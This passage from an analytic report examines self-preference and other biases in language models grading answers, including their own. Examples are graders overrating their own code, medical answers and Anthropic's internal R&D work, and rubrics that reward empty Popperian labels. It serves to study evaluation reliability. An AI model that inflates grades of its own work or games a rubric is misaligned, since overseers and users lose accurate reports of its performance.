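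This is good evidence that familiarity affects grading, but weaker evidence that it explains self-preference. GPT-4, the grader with the largest bias, was one of the two whose perplexities the researchers couldn't obtain. And oasst-pythia-12b's own replies were more familiar to it than other models' replies, and its grades favoured familiar replies more than people's did, yet its measured self-preference was slightly negative. Low perplexity may also go with a conventional style or an easier question, and the researchers compared existing replies rather than rewording them to change perplexity alone.

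If familiarity fully explained self-preference, comparing equally familiar answers should remove it. Pombal and colleagues tested this by sorting each grader's inputs into four groups by perplexity. In the most familiar group, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, 1.03 on HealthBench (a benchmark of medical conversations), and 0.94 on IFEval, which is compatible with no bias. The other three groups contained too few of the graders' own outputs to be useful. The most familiar group was also wide, covering a quarter of all outputs, so a grader's own text may still have been the most familiar part of it.

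### Sharing the grader's mistakes

A model that grades without an answer key tends to accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. This can happen even when the model doesn't recognise the answer as its own and the wording is unfamiliar.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a grader works out its own answer to each of 100 questions and passes any reply that matches. It is right on 70 questions. Models X and Y are each right on 60, including 50 that the grader also gets right. But X makes the grader's exact mistake on 15 questions, and Y on only 5:

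| | Model X | Model Y | The grader's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers that match the grader's | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Wrong answers that match the grader's | 15 | 5 | 30 |
| Score from the grader | 65 | 55 | 100 |
| Deserved score | 60 | 60 | 70 |

X scores ten points higher than Y although they are equally good, and the grader gives its own answers full marks. A consistent rule that does not depend on authorship has therefore strongly favoured the grader's own answers and, less strongly, those of a model that resembles it.

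Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether real graders favour models that resemble them in this way. They gave 39 models 8,707 exam questions from MMLU-Pro, once as multiple choice and once in open form. Nine graders marked the open answers right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each grader.

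Two accurate models will agree often just by being right, so the similarity measure corrects for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In a simplified version of the measure, based only on whether each answer is right or wrong, two models with 80% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If this happens on 84% instead, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The full measure, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

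A grader's scores correlated with its similarity to the models it graded, at an average of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects accuracy, because better models also tend to be more similar to a good grader. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were still significant for all nine graders. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

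These correlations compare whole models, so they don't show that graders passed the specific answers containing mistakes the graders would also make. Models that make similar mistakes may also write in similar ways, so familiar wording could also explain the correlations. Multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect control too, because a model may do better or worse when it has to write out an answer.

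Individual verdicts provide some evidence that even unrelated graders miss some of the same faults, perhaps because those faults are hard for any model to detect. Pombal and colleagues took criteria that every tested model had failed and compared the verdicts of five graders from different families. A perfect grader would fail all of this work, but the graders agreed more than chance about which failures to pass, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.154 on LiveCodeBench. Missing the same faults inflates all scores, but it produces self-preference only if the faults a grader misses match its own failures more closely than its rivals'.

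### Training on the grader's answers

Developers often train models on text written by a stronger model. If the stronger model later grades the trained model's answers, it may reward habits that it passed on. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses its title phrase for the inflated scores that result when the grader is related to the model that wrote the training data. The two may be the same model, one may descend from the other, or both may belong to the same family. The trained model could also pick up mistakes, but Li and colleagues define the problem in terms of irrelevant features such as style, format and wording.

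To test this, the researchers had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B as students on each teacher's answers, starting from versions without instruction training to reduce the influence of other models. Finally, they compared two students at a time and had both students' teachers grade the comparison.

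The preference leakage score is based on the win rate a teacher gives its own student, minus the average of both teachers' win rates for that student, divided by that average. For example, if a student's own teacher gives it a 60% win rate and the other teacher gives it 40%, the average is 50%, and the difference of 10 points is 20% of that average. The final score is the average of the two students' results.

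| Teachers | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that most pairs show the bias, but the near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 needs explaining. If a comparison has no ties, a win for one student is a loss for the other, so the score measures only how much the two teachers disagree in favour of their own students. It doesn't show whether both teachers are biased or only one. Every large score involves Gemini, so it may have been the only strongly biased grader. Alternatively, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may share enough preferences for their biases to cancel.

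Even so, this experiment has an advantage over Goel and colleagues' correlations because the researchers controlled what each student learned. When they mixed one teacher's answers with human-written text or text from other models, the bias grew with that teacher's share of the training data. The smallest students also tended to show more bias than larger ones. Li and colleagues conjecture that small models may pick up only frequent surface features, such as formatting. If they are right, this would point to familiar style more than shared mistakes as the source of the bias.

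### Being told who wrote the answer

The causes so far depend on the answer itself revealing or resembling the grader, but a prompt can also state who wrote the answer. Panickssery and colleagues tested this in 2024 by putting true or false source labels on the summaries. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary carried their own label, but the labels had no clear effect on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2.

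*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated labels from writing style by having models choose sentences instead of writing them. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 story constraints from a fixed list of 200. Each constraint was a single sentence describing an event, character, setting or style. All ten models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities.

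Every model chose from the same sentences, so no selection contained the model's own phrasing. The choices still differed between models, and a simple classifier correctly identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

In the blind part of the experiment, seven of the ten models gave their own selections a higher average than other models' selections. After adjusting for each grader's severity and each selector's quality, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.181 points. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores for every quality. Without those two graders, the estimate fell to 0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

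The original 0.181 may be the same artefact that appeared in the cross-grading table when one grader gave everyone 55. An analysis that let the effect vary by grader found no significant average effect, but the effect differed widely between graders, with a standard deviation of at least 0.41 points, so an average near zero doesn't mean that every grader was neutral.

For the labelled part, the researchers paired each grader's own selections with other models' selections that it had rated about equally when blind. They then showed each selection under both labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", without naming any model. This gives a 2×2 design, in which the true source and the stated source vary independently. The average scores were:

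| True source | Label: "your own selection" | Label: "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The grader | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Labelling a selection as the grader's own rather than another model's raised the average score by about 0.43 points, and the true source made almost no difference. All ten graders gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their blind scores, six raised selections labelled as their own and lowered those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro mainly raised selections labelled as their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered those labelled as another model's. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels.

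The similar scores in each column are weak evidence against ordinary self-preference, because the pairing had already removed most of it. If a grader had overrated its own selection by 0.3 points when blind, the researchers would have paired it with another model's selection that deserved 0.3 points more. The labelled experiment shows that a label can change a score, but only the blind experiment provides evidence on whether a grader favours its own work without one.

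The label may also suggest how good an answer will be. "Another language model" could suggest average machine output, which a grader might mark down without favouring itself. Labels such as "a human editor" or "an expert model" would help to separate this effect from self-preference. Chae and colleagues had a good reason to avoid real names. They describe an earlier experiment by Saraf and colleagues (2025) in which the name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them.

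In a smaller experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.20 on a 10-point scale and novelty by 0.24 but lowered feasibility by 0.12, which suggests that the effect isn't simply generosity. Both experiments used open-ended tasks, and nobody had checked the story rubric against human ratings. Many benchmarks don't tell the grader who wrote an answer, so the label effect can't explain self-preference there unless the grader infers authorship from the text. Chae and colleagues suggest that a grader that recognises its own writing might respond as if the answer were labelled "own". Their blind graders may have missed a pattern that the classifier could detect.

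### Bias towards relatives

If graders favour their own answers because the wording is familiar or because they make the same mistakes, they should also favour models from the same family, which often have training data in common. They should also favour an unrelated model that writes or errs in the same way. If graders favour answers they recognise as their own, they should favour a related model only when they mistake its text for their own. A label reading "another language model" gives a grader no reason to favour related models over rivals, because it describes both equally well.

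Models sometimes favour answers from other models in their family. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write captions for 4,500 images and score their own and one another's captions. After adjusting for grader severity and caption quality, the researchers found that all twelve favoured their own captions, and that some models in the LLaVA family also favoured one another's. They suggest overlapping training data and reused connectors, the components that pass image information to the language model, as possible causes. However, they compared existing models and didn't vary either factor.

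The results of Pombal and colleagues don't fully fit the idea that models favour answers they recognise as their own. On LiveCodeBench, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B wrongly passed about 3% of the tests that unrelated models had failed, 20% of those it had failed itself and roughly 30% of those failed by GPT-5, a related model. If recognition were the main cause, it should have favoured its own answers most. However, GPT-5's few failures may be unusually hard to spot, which would raise the 30% figure even without family bias. On HealthBench, the two Llama graders were stricter with each other's answers than with those of unrelated models, the reverse of what we would expect if graders favoured familiar answers.

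Blind tests that change one property at a time could separate the causes:

| Change to the test | If recognition causes the bias | If familiarity does | If shared mistakes do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the grader's answer so that it no longer recognises it, but keep the perplexity and the mistakes | Bias falls | Little change | Little change |
| Replace it with another model's answer of equal perplexity and quality but different mistakes | Bias falls | Little change | Bias falls |
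| Give the grader the correct answer | Little change | Little change | Bias falls |

Layered-VQA already comes close to running the last test. Its graders had the correct answers and still showed a small average preference for their own replies, so shared mistakes about the answer are unlikely to be the only cause. The first test is harder to run because most rewording changes perplexity as well as recognition.

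A variation on the preference leakage experiment could test whether a grader favours related models because they share its mistakes or its wording. One student model would learn from the grader's answers after another model had reworded them, which would keep the mistakes but remove most of the wording. A second student would learn from correct answers that the grader had reworded. If the grader overrated only the first student, shared mistakes would be the likelier cause. If it overrated only the second, the researchers could ask it which texts it had written and check whether it gave extra credit to those it identified as its own or to everything in a familiar style.

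## Self-grading with rubrics and in developers' reports

A grader that chooses the better of two answers can favour its own without identifying any fault in the other. Yes/no criteria make this harder because the grader doesn't compare answers or give an overall mark. Pombal and colleagues tested whether such criteria eliminate self-preference.

### Criteria that a program can check

The study used twelve models from five families: three sizes of Gemma 3, two Llama 4 models, three sizes of Qwen 3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Each model answered the benchmark questions and then graded all twelve sets of answers, one criterion at a time. The grading prompts didn't identify the model that had written each answer.

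Two of the benchmarks have criteria that a program can check. IFEval consists of 541 prompts with simple instructions. For LiveCodeBench, the researchers turned each of the 5,685 tests for 177 programming problems into a criterion. The grader had to read a program and predict whether it would pass the test, and running the program gave the correct verdict.

Pombal and colleagues' ratio covers only criteria that an answer really failed:

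ratio = (share of its own failed criteria that the grader passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failed criteria that it passes)

"Unrelated" excludes the grader's own family. A ratio of 2 means that a grader overlooks its own failures twice as often as other models'.

GPT-5 had the highest ratio on LiveCodeBench, 20.15, although it was also the most accurate grader, with 97% of its verdicts correct. To see how both can be true, suppose a grader judges 1,000 tests of its own programs and 1,000 of an unrelated model's. Its own programs fail 20 tests, and it wrongly passes 8 of them, or 40%. The other model's programs fail 200, and it wrongly passes 4, or 2%. The ratio of these two rates is 20. But if the grader makes no other mistakes, only 12 of its 2,000 verdicts are wrong, and the 8 wrong passes of its own programs raise its score only from 98.0% to 98.8%. If it had wrongly passed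 8 of the other model's failures instead of 4, the ratio would have been 10, with no change in how it treated its own work.

The real figures follow a similar pattern. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the points that each grader gained by passing its own failures more often than those of unrelated models:

| Grader on LiveCodeBench | Accuracy | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio | Points gained |
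|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 2.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 67% | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 | 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 | −0.6 |

GPT-5's programs failed only 337 tests, but GPT-5 wrongly marked 128 of them as passed. Llama 4 Maverick has a far lower ratio but gained over three times as many points, because its programs failed 2,095 tests. Gemma 3 12B showed no self-preference, but its wrong passes added about 21 points to its own score, before subtracting any tests it wrongly failed. Its leniency raised other models' scores too. The ratio is therefore a reasonable way to detect unequal treatment, but a poor guide to how far a self-graded score is from the correct one.

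Eight of the twelve graders had ratios significantly above 1 on LiveCodeBench. The confidence intervals used for that count are probably too narrow, because Pombal and colleagues resampled the tests individually. Each problem has 32 tests on average, and one bug can fail many of them, so GPT-5's 337 failures may come from a fairly small number of programs. If GPT-5 misjudged one program, it may have misjudged many of its tests.

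### Whether a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot

GPT-5's failures may also be harder to judge than a weaker model's. A small model's program might crash on the first test, while GPT-5's might fail only on an unusual input that GPT-5 overlooks both when writing the program and when grading it.

Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping programs according to how accurately all twelve graders had judged them. Within these groups, GPT-5's ratio was mostly lower than 20 but still high, at 13.7 and 14.7 on the harder programs and 7.4 on easier ones. In the easiest group that contained any of its failures, where the graders were right 80 to 90% of the time, GPT-5 wrongly passed none of them, so any favouritism appeared only on programs that were harder to judge.

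A stricter comparison used only tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 (209 tests) and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B (247 tests). These ratios are uncertain (the interval for Qwen runs from about 6 to 39), and one program's failure can be more obvious than another's on the same test. Even so, a difference this large on the same tests is hard to attribute entirely to difficulty. Part of it may still come from GPT-5 repeating its own mistakes when it grades.

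The evidence from IFEval is weaker. Eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but the paper reports only two as statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on 7 wrong passes among 32 failed instructions. With two fewer wrong passes, the ratio would have been 1.05.

A more accurate grader can have a worse ratio. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded IFEval with its reasoning effort set to low instead of the default, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.56. Setting the effort to medium or high made little further difference. The ratio can rise even if a grader makes fewer mistakes about its own answers, as long as its mistakes about other models' answers fall faster. A developer who chose the setting with the lowest ratio would have picked the less accurate grader.

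### Medical answers

HealthBench's criteria are often matters of judgment. OpenAI built the benchmark with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, which range from factual accuracy to tone. Each criterion has a weight that the grader doesn't see, and some criteria deduct points for faults.

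No program can check these criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five graders, one from each family, as the reference. They subtracted the reference score from each grader's score for each model, then removed the grader's average leniency. On this measure, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B by 10.9.

GPT-5 and Gemma 3 4B account for most of what Pombal and colleagues describe as a clear pattern of graders overrating themselves. The other ten graders overrated themselves by about 0.1 points on average, and five of the twelve slightly underrated themselves.

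Gemma 3 4B is a weak grader that agreed with the reference on only 71% of verdicts. It may have underrated GPT-5, the best model, by 12.5 points because it has trouble telling good answers from bad. But that can't explain why it overrated itself by 10.9 points but the two Llama models, whose answers were worse than its own, by only 1.6 and 0.5. It also overrated the two larger models in its family, by 8.5 and 5.8 points, so it was probably rewarding something the family's answers have in common.

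Poor discrimination would have worked against GPT-5, because its answers had the highest reference score. The more serious doubt is that the panel's reference score for GPT-5 may be a little low, since both Claude graders also scored it higher than the panel did, by 1.0 and 1.9 points, after their leniency was removed.

The ratios show a similar pattern. GPT-5 passed 8.3% of the criteria that the panel said its own answers had failed, compared with 5.4% for unrelated models, a ratio of 1.54. The two Llama graders had ratios of 0.71 and 0.80, and the two Claude graders 0.90 and 0.93. A model with a ratio below 1 can still overrate itself. Llama 4 Scout, at 0.80, did so by 2.6 points because its answers failed about twice as many criteria as GPT-5's, leaving more for any lenient grader to overlook.

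Some of these results depend on the comparison group and the reference panel. When Pombal and colleagues compared each grader only with models whose answers were of similar quality, Claude Haiku's ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.13 and GPT-5's fell to 1.38. When they left each grader's own family out of the reference panel, gpt-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00, which suggested no bias, to 1.26. The Llama graders' ratios hardly changed in either check.

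### Vulnerable criteria and pairwise choice

Pombal and colleagues also asked which HealthBench criteria make self-preference worse. They fitted a regression to the verdicts on 400 conversations, controlling for each grader's leniency and each conversation's difficulty. They used it to estimate how much the odds of undeserved credit rose when the grader had written the response itself, and compared the increase for each kind of criterion with the increase for the others.

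The effect was largest for criteria tagged "communication", where the extra factor was about 6.5. Its 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 38, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The factor was a little over 2 for emergency referrals and global health. It was much smaller, at 1.08, but more precisely estimated for negative criteria, where a grader gives undeserved credit by missing a fault.

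The regression only partly supports the view that self-preference is a risk for criteria about style but not for criteria about fact. Criteria labeled as communication quality showed no more self-preference than criteria about accuracy, and the length of a criterion showed no effect either. A definite answer reduces self-preference only if the grader can work it out, and LiveCodeBench, where every criterion has a definite answer, produced the largest ratios of all.

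Rubrics seem to reduce self-preference compared with pairwise choice. Pombal and colleagues had the nine open-weight models grade IFEval answers in four ways, with the same criteria in each prompt: one criterion at a time, all criteria at once, a single overall score, or a choice between two answers. Pairwise choice produced much more self-preference than the other three. The researchers suggest that a grader recognises its own answer more easily when another model's answer is next to it.

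An overall score did about as well as separate criteria, so the benefit may come more from judging each answer on its own than from dividing the grade into criteria. Among the rubric methods, asking about one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than asking about all of them together. A benchmark designer might still ask about each criterion separately to keep one verdict from influencing the next, at the risk of slightly more self-preference.

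### Checking a medical grader against physicians

OpenAI's standard grader for HealthBench is its own GPT-4.1, so some of the published scores are GPT-4.1's grades of itself or of other OpenAI models. Arora and colleagues (2025), who created the benchmark, had physicians and model graders decide whether answers met certain criteria, then measured how well the models' verdicts matched the physicians'.

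The measure is a balanced F1 score, which gives equal weight to criteria that the physicians said an answer met and criteria they said it didn't. Without this balance, a grader could score well by always saying yes if most answers met most criteria. Perfect agreement scores 1, and coin tosses score about 0.5. Pombal and colleagues tested five large graders, which scored between 0.61 and 0.68. The researchers describe anything above 0.6 as within the range that HealthBench's creators consider solid. Physicians also disagree with one another, so a score of 1 isn't a realistic target.

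This test shows that the graders do better than chance at a difficult task, but not whether they are impartial. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick all scored 0.64, but their self-preference ratios on HealthBench were 1.54, 0.93 and 0.71. A grader can make the same number of mistakes whether they are spread evenly or mostly favour its own answers. To test for self-preference, the physicians would have to judge enough of the grader's own answers, and enough from other models, to compare its errors on the two groups.

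### Claude's ratings of its own conversations

Developers also use their models to measure how well those models work outside benchmarks. For its *Economic Index* report of January 2026, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer questions about anonymised transcripts of Claude's use. One question was how successful Claude had been, so Claude was grading its own work.

The full report uses these success rates to estimate how exposed different jobs are to AI. Anthropic weights each task that Claude covers in an occupation by Claude's success rate and the task's importance to the job. It also reports that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer, and notes that outside tests of long tasks show the same trend.

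That agreement supports the trend but not the level. Suppose Claude's true success rate is 80% on short tasks and 50% on long ones, and it overrates itself by 10 points on both. The reported rates, 90% and 60%, would show the correct 30-point drop, but an occupation made up equally of short and long tasks would get an exposure of 75% instead of 65%. The direction of any real error is unknown. A grader with only a transcript may score too high because it can't tell whether the user's code worked the next day, or too low because it can't tell whether a user who left without a word got what they wanted. Researchers could check the level by asking a sample of users how the work turned out.

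### Anthropic's index of automated research

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing an R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses internal data because public benchmarks, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, can't show how much AI systems speed up AI development, and because only the company has the records.

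Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. By August, 26% of the work had reached AL4, up from less than 1% in February, and over 90% had reached at least AL3. None had reached AL5. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March.

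Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records, and had its own models rate the work. This is a looser kind of self-grading than on a benchmark, because Claude and Anthropic's staff did the work together and the models rated how much of it Claude had done, not how good it was. A model's preference for its own answers may not carry over to judging who did what, and none of the experiments on self-preference has tested whether it does.

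Ordinary misclassification could still affect the result, and more so in August than in February. Suppose the rater mistakes a tenth of AL3 work for AL4 and makes no other errors. If 8% of the work in February is at AL3 and none is at AL4, the index would be 0.8%. If 70% is at AL3 and 20% at AL4 in August, it would be 27%. The same rater's error grows from less than 1 point to 7 because much more of the work is at AL3. Most of the rise here is still real. A rater that gave AL4 too rarely would instead make the figure too low.

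If Claude documents its steps more fully than people document the thinking behind a request, even an impartial reader of the records would tend to overstate Claude's share. Replacing Claude as the grader with another company's model wouldn't fix that, but interviewing the people who worked on a sample of the tasks might.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the company plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access to internal data, to monitor measures such as this one. This was still a plan when Anthropic published the 26% figure. The most useful check would be for people to rate a random sample of the same records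 without seeing Claude's ratings.

Researchers at Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far they thought current AI systems automate it. They call the list a first attempt. The ratings cover types of task, whereas Anthropic's index measures shares of one company's work, so the two can't be compared directly. For example, most of the tasks could have low ratings even if a few highly automated ones made up a large share of the work.

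### An outside assessment

In November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR published the results of a first outside investigation, for which it had extensive access to internal data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI speeds up the company's research, not the share of work that AI leads. Claude could lead a quarter of the work and barely affect the pace if that quarter wasn't what slowed the researchers down. METR also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk, so readers can't check the reasoning.

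The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Six weeks earlier, he adds, Anthropic had reported a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report published with the model. The two figures are compatible because Anthropic's was a minimum, but METR's outside estimate was higher.

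METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also suggests that Anthropic may have underestimated its models. It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A developer may want a high score in a product comparison and a low one in a risk assessment, so errors in its own figures may not always flatter the model.

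Some disputes about such figures have little to do with who did the grading. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines Anthropic's claim about the productivity gain from its Mythos model. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain about ten times larger than the one it observed, or roughly fortyfold. Redwood Research's author guesses that making staff work about five times faster would be enough, so a fourfold gain would already come close. An impartial measurement of productivity would not settle this disagreement, because the two sides differ over how faster work by staff affects the overall pace of progress.

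## How a benchmark's vocabulary sways the grader

A vocabulary halo can raise a score even when the grader has no tie to the tested model. It occurs when an answer repeats the rubric's name for a concept and the grader treats the name as evidence that the answer demonstrates the concept.

To avoid this on the invented ledger benchmark, the grader would have to work out which claim lacks support and whether the answer identifies it. That takes some understanding of the subject, while spotting a familiar term takes almost none, so the halo is probably largest on questions the grader finds hard.

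### Nonsense essays

Automated essay marking had a similar problem before language models did the grading. Les Perelman, a critic of such systems, created the B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, which mixes three keywords from the user with obscure words to produce a meaningless essay. In 2014 he showed that e-rater, which marks essays for an American graduate-school entrance exam, consistently gave these essays a 5 or 6 on a scale of 1 to 6, according to *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020).

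Rare words may have raised the program's scores, but an evaluator can't assume that every grader rewards the same kind of word. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (2020) examined two later neural-network systems, SkipFlow and MANN, which gave one BABEL essay 22 and 18 marks out of 30. Neither system checked grammar or logic. In MANN, rare words such as "legerdemain" lowered the score, and common ones such as "demonstration" raised it.

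A current language model would probably detect a page of gibberish, but a relevant, fluent answer whose key terms lack substance is harder to detect.

### A coding prompt in the language of Popper

Developers often share "skills", reusable instructions that they load into a model's prompt. One skill tells a coding model to follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a hypothesis earns its standing by surviving serious attempts to refute it. The model must treat its program as a conjecture, design severe tests for it, score how severe they are, and revise. A test is severe if a wrong program would very probably fail it.

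İşcan (2026), in *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, asked whether this skill improves programs or only makes them sound more rigorous. He or she compared prompts that add the skill's parts one at a time, along with a placebo prompt of similar length that gives general coding advice without mentioning Popper's ideas. İşcan fixed the hypotheses and thresholds in a public repository before collecting data.

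In the first stage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded outputs against a ten-part rubric without knowing which prompt had produced them. In the second, unit tests checked programs that the same model had written:

| Prompt | Mean rubric score (out of 20) | Programs that passed the unit tests |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 4.62 | 95.1% |
| Popperian labels as headings, with nothing beneath them | 9.11 | 95.7% |
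| Labels and a numbered procedure | 13.22 | not tested |
| Labels, procedure and a formula for severity | 14.00 | not tested |
| Full Popperian skill | 14.38 | 95.7% |
| Placebo | not reported | 96.9% |

The skill tripled the rubric scores, but this may overstate how much the work improved. Nearly half of the rise came from the headings alone, which added 4.49 points. The procedure added 4.11 and the severity formula only 0.78, which could be chance. İşcan attributes the gain from the headings to structure, but they also introduced Popper's terms, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from each.

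### An answer with labels and no code

To find out whether the words could earn marks by themselves, İşcan made up a test answer that contained the severity labels but no code and no procedure. The grader gave it 10 out of 20 points for substance. Real outputs from the matching prompt, the one with the severity formula, averaged 14.0:

halo ratio = score of the label-only answer / mean score of real answers = 10 / 14.0 = 0.714

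İşcan had decided in advance to call any ratio above 0.70 a halo. A score of 9 instead of 10 would have given a ratio of 0.643, so the verdict depends on one point given to one artificial answer. The score of 10 is better evidence than the ratio, because an answer with no code should have earned very little for substance.

If both figures are on the same scale, as the calculation implies, the label-only answer also scored more than twice as high as the average real output from the model with no skill. That suggests the rubric mostly rewards Popperian presentation, in which case some of the fault lies with the rubric rather than the grader.

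The ratio also lacks a comparison with an empty answer in ordinary words. If a reply made up of plain headings, such as "Plan" and "Checks", would have received 6 points, Popper's terms would account for only 4 of the 10.

İşcan tested the same grader's reliability by having it score outputs repeatedly. The intraclass correlation (ICC), a standard measure of reliability, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between outputs rather than from rescoring. The grader's ICC was 0.959, where 1 is perfect, but a high ICC doesn't rule out bias, because a grader can give the same undeserved credit every time.

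Different graders agreed much less. Krippendorff's alpha for Claude Sonnet, Opus and Haiku was 0.544, below the 0.667 that researchers conventionally require for even tentative conclusions. Higher agreement would not have ruled out bias from the benchmark's vocabulary, because all three models come from Anthropic and may respond to the same labels.

Sunkavalli found a similar gap between consistency and accuracy in essay marking. One or two readings by the same model were enough for a dependable score. But on three of the four sets of essays, the best model came no closer to the human scores than two trained raters came to each other.

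### What the unit tests found

In the second stage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote programs for 163 short Python problems from HumanEval+, a benchmark that averages about 764 unit tests per problem. Impressive wording can't help a program pass these tests. The model solved 155 problems with no skill, 156 with the labels, 156 with the full skill and 158 with the placebo.

İşcan had predicted that the skill would add at least 5 percentage points. With 155 problems already solved, even a perfect score would have added only 4.9 points. The benchmark was too easy for this model, so the result doesn't show that the skill would be useless on harder problems.

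The two stages also used different tasks. The rubric scores come from three cases that İşcan prepared by hand, not from the HumanEval+ programs. The table therefore doesn't show the same outputs gaining ten points on the rubric while their correctness stayed flat. Scoring the same programs with both the rubric and unit tests would make the case much stronger.

İşcan repeated the unit tests with Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a very small model with far more room to improve. It made eight attempts at each of 164 problems, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed. The model solved 34.8% with no skill, 56.7% with either the full Popper skill or its labels alone, and 54.3% with the placebo, which gave general coding advice. The extra instructions clearly helped, but the placebo did almost as well as the full skill. The full skill may still have a modest advantage, since the 95% confidence interval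 for its lead over the placebo runs from −4.3 to 9.2 points.

İşcan attributes the gain to the structure that all three prompts provide, but part of it may come from better formatting. The testing program has to find a function in the model's reply before it can run anything, and a small model may present its code more cleanly when it has more instructions. A breakdown of the failures by type, which İşcan lists as future work, would help show whether formatting contributed.

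The small model also rated its own eight full-skill attempts at each problem against the Popperian rubric, and İşcan kept the highest-rated one. The selected attempts were correct 25.6% of the time. A random draw from the same attempts gave 26.8%, and the expected average for random choice was 24.9%, so choosing by rating was no better than chance.

The model chose the attempt at the same position in the list in 60% of cases, compared with 12.5% if its choices had been spread evenly. İşcan never varied the order, so the model may have preferred either that position or something about the attempts in it.

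Self-grading was worse than no grading. The first of the eight attempts, which used the most likely next word at every step, passed 37.2% of the time. Always keeping that attempt would have beaten the model's own selection by more than 11 points. The model was too weak a grader to recognise its better programs. Self-preference doesn't explain the result, because the model wrote every candidate.

İşcan is the study's only author and tested only one skill, so replication by another group would be valuable. For now, the halo result is a good demonstration that a repeatable grader can reward empty labels, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

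### Answers written to fool a rubric

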